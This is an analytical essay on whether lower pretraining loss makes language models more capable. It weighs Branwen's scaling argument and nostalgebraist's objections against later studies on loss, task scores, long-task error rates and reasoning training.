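A training run can reach exactly the loss that was forecast and still produce a model that is only slightly better at predicting tokens. The case for paying for the run therefore depends on step 4 of the 2020 argument, that lower loss brings greater ability. Few people in this debate deny that a model with a low enough loss would be very capable. They disagree about whether the reductions that companies can afford bring enough ability to matter.

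### The last bits

Branwen's case in *The Scaling Hypothesis* starts from the order in which a model learns. The essay illustrates it with rough figures from watching small networks learn to predict text one character at a time:

| What the model has learned | Loss (bits per character) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common each letter is, and how often spaces come | about 5 |
| Which words exist, and how punctuation works | 3 to 4 |
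| Which words tend to appear together | under 3 |
| How to write sentences that mean something | about 2 |
| How to sound human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 |

Spelling matters at nearly every character, so a model learns it early and its loss drops fast. The things it has left to learn come up rarely. In one of Branwen's examples, Janelle eats some ice cream "because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that gives "he" and "she" equal odds has a loss of one bit on that word. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, this is 0.014 bits per character, and few sentences depend on a pronoun. Branwen estimates that mistakes such as describing someone as alive and then as dead ten sentences later account for less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

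Once a model has mastered grammar and style, any further improvement must come from something else. Branwen thinks it must come from knowing that ice cream in a freezer doesn't melt, or from working out who is scheming against whom at a dinner party. In Branwen's phrase, "the last bits are deepest". Something similar may be true of people. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug without dropping it, but people differ in how they make rare decisions, and a single bad one can send a person to prison.

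Models do seem to learn common patterns first, but what they learn last may not be deep, because obscure football scores are rare too. Branwen answers that memorizing eventually takes more space than learning a general method. A network could probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition takes up, but it can't store every sum on the internet. This argument works for arithmetic, where a short rule replaces a long list. Football scores follow no such rule, and a model can keep lowering its loss for a long time by memorizing lists of facts like these.

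Branwen also argues that a model that predicted text as well as people do, at about 0.7 bits per character, would have to understand whatever people understand. But GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token is about 0.58 bits per character, at 4.3 characters per token. As far as losses on different texts can be compared, GPT-3 had already done better than people, and it plainly could not do every job that involves writing. People are poor at guessing the next character, so a model can beat them on stock phrases and trivia while reasoning much worse. The total loss doesn't show which kinds of prediction the model still gets wrong.

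Branwen had long found the argument "logically impeccable" but unconvincing. In practice, it might have required more text than exists, or models far beyond anyone's budget. GPT-3's improvement over GPT-2 changed Branwen's mind, so the size of that improvement matters.

### Bits, nats and the halving that wasn't

Branwen's claim that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss compares a figure in bits with one in nats. The GPT-2 figure, 3.3, is the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of about 10, which Branwen took from a graph. In nats, that loss is 2.30.

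Even when the units match, the two losses were measured on different text. A fairer starting point is a model from the GPT-3 family of about GPT-2's size. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, the forecaster Lukas Finnveden puts such a model's loss at 2.2 nats on the text OpenAI used to test GPT-3.

| Comparison | From | To | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| As quoted | 3.32 bits | 1.73 nats | 48% |
| Both in nats | 2.30 | 1.73 | 25% |
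| Same test text | 2.2 | 1.73 | 21% |
| GPT-3 to Branwen's imagined successor | 1.73 | 1.24 | 28% |

The halving also conflicts with the trend line that Branwen used. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, an increase that should lower the loss by only 18% on that line.

The correction doesn't change the value of compute, because the line relating loss to compute hasn't moved. The smaller fall in loss makes each percentage point look about twice as valuable, which seems to help Branwen's case, but the successor's 28% reduction takes a thousand times the compute instead of 70 times.

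In a footnote to the essay, Branwen guessed that people have about half of GPT-3's loss, or 0.86 nats per token, and calculated that a model would need 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute to match them. That loss is about 0.29 bits per character, which is below even the lowest recent estimates of the lowest possible loss, so probably neither a model nor a person could reach it.

### The objection of 2021

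nostalgebraist accepted the rest of the enthusiast's argument but doubted that one more affordable increase in scale would make a model noticeably smarter. The abilities people care about might lie in a final sliver of loss too thin to measure. If the last bits really are the deepest, that is a reason to worry, since the power law reaches them last and charges the most for them.

nostalgebraist also doubted that anyone had shown GPT-3 to be smarter than GPT-2, the comparison on which enthusiasts relied. OpenAI had mostly tested GPT-3 by putting solved examples in front of a question, and nobody learns French from a hundred sentence pairs. The blogger janus had found that when GPT-3 failed to translate without examples, it often hadn't attempted a translation at all and had produced a blank line or more French. The examples told a competent translator that someone wanted a translation. Larger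 models are better at guessing what a prompt asks for, and their scores mix that skill with the one that the test is supposed to measure.

nostalgebraist preferred to train a model briefly on the task, which is like putting food at the end of a maze to see whether a mouse knows the way. BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller than GPT-3, had done about as well as GPT-3 on most of the tasks in OpenAI's comparison after training of this kind. Either GPT-3 had abilities that prompting didn't reveal, or 500 times the size had added surprisingly little. The comparison was a little unfair to GPT-3, which usually saw fewer examples.

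nostalgebraist's long experience with a blog bot supported the same conclusion. The bot had written 80,138 posts, and nostalgebraist had moved it from a model with 774 million parameters to models with 1.5, 2.7 and then 6.1 billion. Each change was barely noticeable. Larger models wrote for longer before producing nonsense, but the nonsense was just as bad. In one GPT-3 sample, Dumbledore is killed in a Harry Potter plot summary, Harry then finds him in the hospital wing, and the summary turns into a cheerful film review.

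From this nostalgebraist drew some definite predictions about larger language models:

- They would be "highly impactful, but banal", and would automate routine work with language.
- They would not be smart in any way that GPT-3, or really even GPT-2, was not.
- They would stay weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other skills, and little would come of it.
- Their skills would improve gradually, with almost no sudden jumps.

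The prediction about reasoning has failed. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the puzzle that language models solve complex reasoning problems yet fail at simple tasks made longer, which is nearly the reverse of what nostalgebraist expected. The claim that larger models would not be smart in any new way therefore fails too. The prediction of gradual improvement was already in doubt before the draft was public. In a note added that November, nostalgebraist mentioned early BIG-bench results in which performance on some tasks jumped at around 100 billion parameters.

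However, the models that reason well have had a kind of training that GPT-3 never had, and nostalgebraist's objection was to scale. Whether that objection still holds depends on how much of their improvement in reasoning came from lower pretraining loss.

### Extrapolating GPT-3's test scores

Branwen remarked in December 2020 that almost no researcher would say on record what models of one or ten trillion parameters would be able to do. One exception was Finnveden, whose "Extrapolating GPT-N performance" plots the scores of GPT-3 and its seven smaller versions on eleven categories of test against each model's loss. It rescales every score so that 0 is random guessing and 1 is the estimated maximum, fits both straight lines and S-curves, and uses the 2020 scaling laws to estimate what it would cost to reach each loss. The method assumes that loss predicts scores equally well for a small model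 trained on plenty of text and a large model trained on little.

Scores in most categories improved at similar rates as the models grew. On arithmetic and unscrambling letters, scores stayed flat across the smaller models, then rose quickly in the larger ones. On questions that people wrote to fool language models, only the full-sized GPT-3 had begun to improve.

Finnveden judged that near-perfect test scores would require at least three orders of magnitude more compute, costing about $1 billion at 2020 prices. Five or six orders of magnitude, at $100 billion to $1 trillion, would more likely than not be enough. Better algorithms and cheaper chips might bring that cost down to between $1 billion and $10 billion within a decade. Finnveden thought such a model could fairly easily automate customer service and research assistance, but probably not most of the economy. The tests gave little direct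 evidence about whether a model could plan over the long term or come up with new scientific ideas.

In 2022, *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* checked the curves against Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM's average score was right on trend, though some categories were above it and others below. Finnveden had expected two years of better methods to lift the score above the trend, so the result was mildly disappointing. The comparison also tested several assumptions at once, because Google had not published PaLM's loss and Finnveden had to infer it from the model's size and training text.

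### Same loss, same abilities?

If loss determines ability, two models that reach the same loss in different ways should be about equally capable. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested this with more than 6,000 snapshots of models at various stages of training. They fitted

L_task = K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

where L_text is the loss on general text, L_task is the loss on the correct answers to test questions, and each E is a floor. K and κ are fitted constants. Changing a model's size or optimizer settings hardly moved the curve. Neither did replacing the Transformer with Mamba, a very different design. Changing the training text moved it a lot.

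When the training text stays fixed, a lower loss suggests greater ability. But developers change the text from one model to the next, which puts each model on a new curve where the old relation between loss and ability no longer holds.

Loss on the correct answer can also improve when a test score does not. If a model raises the right answer's probability from 1% to 10%, its loss falls, but it gets no credit if it still gives a wrong answer 30%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a Mamba model's loss followed the formula although its score never rose above guessing.

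Task scores are less predictable than loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved predictably with falling loss on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend. Measuring loss on code instead of web pages could reverse which of two training sets looked better for a given task.

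The 39% is not a fixed property of language models. A commonsense test that was irregular in one study improved smoothly in another, and a reading test seemed to show no trend only because the models tested covered too narrow a range of loss. In their 2026 work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues still assume that equal loss on the same training data means equal ability. That assumption is compatible with the irregular results, because loss may determine a model's abilities even if no one can predict them.

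Averaging loss across tokens also discards information. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) fitted the usual S-curve from loss to score on 66 tasks. Its average error was 3.56 percentage points, even though they gave it the model's true future loss. A small neural network given the loss on each token, along with scores from the first fifth of the training run, had an error of 1.99 points. The S-curve's error was about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on familiar ones. On eight of ten standard tests, a simpler version of the network that used only earlier scores predicted scores more accurately than another that also used the average loss.

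Perhaps one can skip the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted scores directly from compute with

−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing, C is compute, and A and α are constants for each test. Suppose α is 0.3, so that ten times the compute halves −ln Q. A score of 6% then goes to 25%, 50%, 71% and 84% over four such steps. The gains grow and then shrink, although the formula is an ordinary power law with no break.

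Across twelve tests, the formula's predictions were off by an average of two percentage points, and Krajewski and colleagues argue that predicting loss first adds a second source of error. This is a good result, but the problem was fairly easy because the largest model had only 6.7 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The fit also left out runs that scored within five points of guessing, where sudden jumps in scores begin.

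Some exceptions persist even between very similar models:

- *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compared ways of pretraining with fewer adjustable numbers. Across 90 snapshots, predictions from loss alone had a correlation of about 0.87 with task results, but the method with the lowest loss was not the best on several kinds of task.
- In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model had a loss of 2.61 nats with one setting for how strongly training shrinks the parameters, and 2.71 with a stronger setting. The second model did noticeably better after further training on specific tasks.
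- *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) found that a wide model with 64 layers had a clearly lower training loss than a narrow one with 256, and slightly worse task results.

At Chinchilla's scale, a tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by less than a tenth of a nat. Task results are therefore a better guide than loss for a developer choosing between two designs. These exceptions matter less for the 2020 argument, which compares models that differ hugely in scale. For such models, the general direction of step 4 is well supported, but the rate at which ability improves remains hard to predict.

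### Small errors and long tasks

A slow improvement in accuracy can still make a large practical difference if a task has many steps. In a reply to nostalgebraist's draft, janus pointed out that a model with 90% accuracy on each token almost never gets through a 100-token task without a fatal mistake, while one with 99.9% usually does. Sinha and colleagues turned the same idea into a formula. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently, and can't correct mistakes, it completes H steps with probability p^H. Setting that equal to a required success rate s gives

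H = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a percentage point to the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times longer. When accuracy is close to 100%, the length of that task, H, is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles H.

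nostalgebraist replied that ordinary writing also takes many correct steps, yet its quality improves smoothly with scale. The dramatic change appears only while accuracy passes through the right range for a given task.

The formula shows that small gains can be valuable, but it doesn't show that pretraining supplies them fast enough. If errors fell in proportion to the loss, with the 2020 exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute would lengthen tasks by only 12%. Sinha and colleagues cite measurements by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in which the length of software tasks that leading models complete half the time doubled every seven months. With compute growing fivefold a year, or about 2.6-fold in seven months, errors would have to fall as the 0.74 power of compute to produce that doubling. That is about fifteen times the exponent for loss. If better algorithms also cut the compute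 needed by two-thirds each year, the required exponent drops to 0.44, still far above the exponent for loss.

The calculation is crude because METR measures tasks by how long they take people, and the number of steps may not grow in proportion to that time, but the gap is very large. Pretraining alone could close it only if the gains fell mostly on the few tokens where long tasks go wrong, roughly as Branwen's last-bits argument suggests. Otherwise, another kind of training must account for much of the gap.

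Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of model size with a deliberately repetitive task. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, then supplied one word per turn and asked for a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, with no sign of diminishing returns, though each family had at most four sizes. Even the best model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

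It fell so soon partly because accuracy doesn't stay constant, although the formula assumes it does. When Sinha and colleagues inserted mistakes into the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes in later ones. Models with over 200 billion parameters had nearly perfect accuracy at turn 100 if the record was clean, but their accuracy still fell if it contained mistakes. This resembles what nostalgebraist saw in the blog bot, where one mistake led to nonsense and greater size didn't fix the problem.

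### What reasoning training added

Reasoning in writing before each answer, which Qwen3 models had learned to do through reinforcement learning, kept their accuracy from falling even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful answers, whereas pretraining teaches it to continue text.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The last column applies their formula in reverse and is only a rough guide:

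| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied error per step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, answering directly | under 4 | over 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 100 | under 0.22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.05% |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% |

The comparison between DeepSeek's V3 and R1 is the most useful one. R1 is the reasoning version of V3, so V3's pretraining loss can't explain the difference between them. The number of steps rose more than 25-fold from V3 to R1. Some of this gain came from using more compute on each answer rather than from reinforcement learning, since asking ordinary models to write out their steps also helped considerably. The task is also artificial and supplies the plan and all the necessary facts, so R1's advantage on real work could be much smaller or larger.

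GPT-5 supports the same conclusion. OpenAI relied more on the later stages of training and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used less compute than it had for GPT-4.5. A better pretraining recipe may also have helped, but OpenAI did not produce GPT-5 by moving further along the compute axis of the 2020 graph.

It is tempting to ask what percentage of today's ability comes from pretraining. I would not trust any single figure.

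Without its written reasoning, R1 would presumably fall back to around V3's four steps, and without pretraining there would be no V3 to train with rewards. Nearly all of the result can therefore be credited to each stage, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Companies also don't release the pretrained versions of their leading models, so outsiders can't measure what the later stages added.

Most of the improvement on reasoning and long tasks since 2024 probably came from reinforcement learning and longer written reasoning. The loss has fallen too slowly to explain it, and the DeepSeek comparison shows how much those methods can add. Pretraining still supplies the knowledge and fluency that these methods build on, and larger models also lasted longer in Sinha and colleagues' experiments when they reasoned in writing.

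Branwen had expected a combination of this sort. In the 2020 essay, Branwen imagined a much larger model, trained on video and other data as well as text, as the backbone of an agent that learns and plans by reinforcement. According to a note from October 2025, this is roughly what happened. nostalgebraist, though doubtful about scale alone, came close to the same idea. In reply to janus, nostalgebraist described human reasoning as a game between a "babbler", which produces fluent text much as GPT does, and a critic that rejects most of it. nostalgebraist's original draft had also allowed that language models might one day be parts of an AGI. nostalgebraist was wrong to predict that little would come of the models' reasoning. The doubt about scale alone has held up better, given that V3, a model with 670 billion parameters, can't reliably add four numbers from a list unless it writes out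 the steps.
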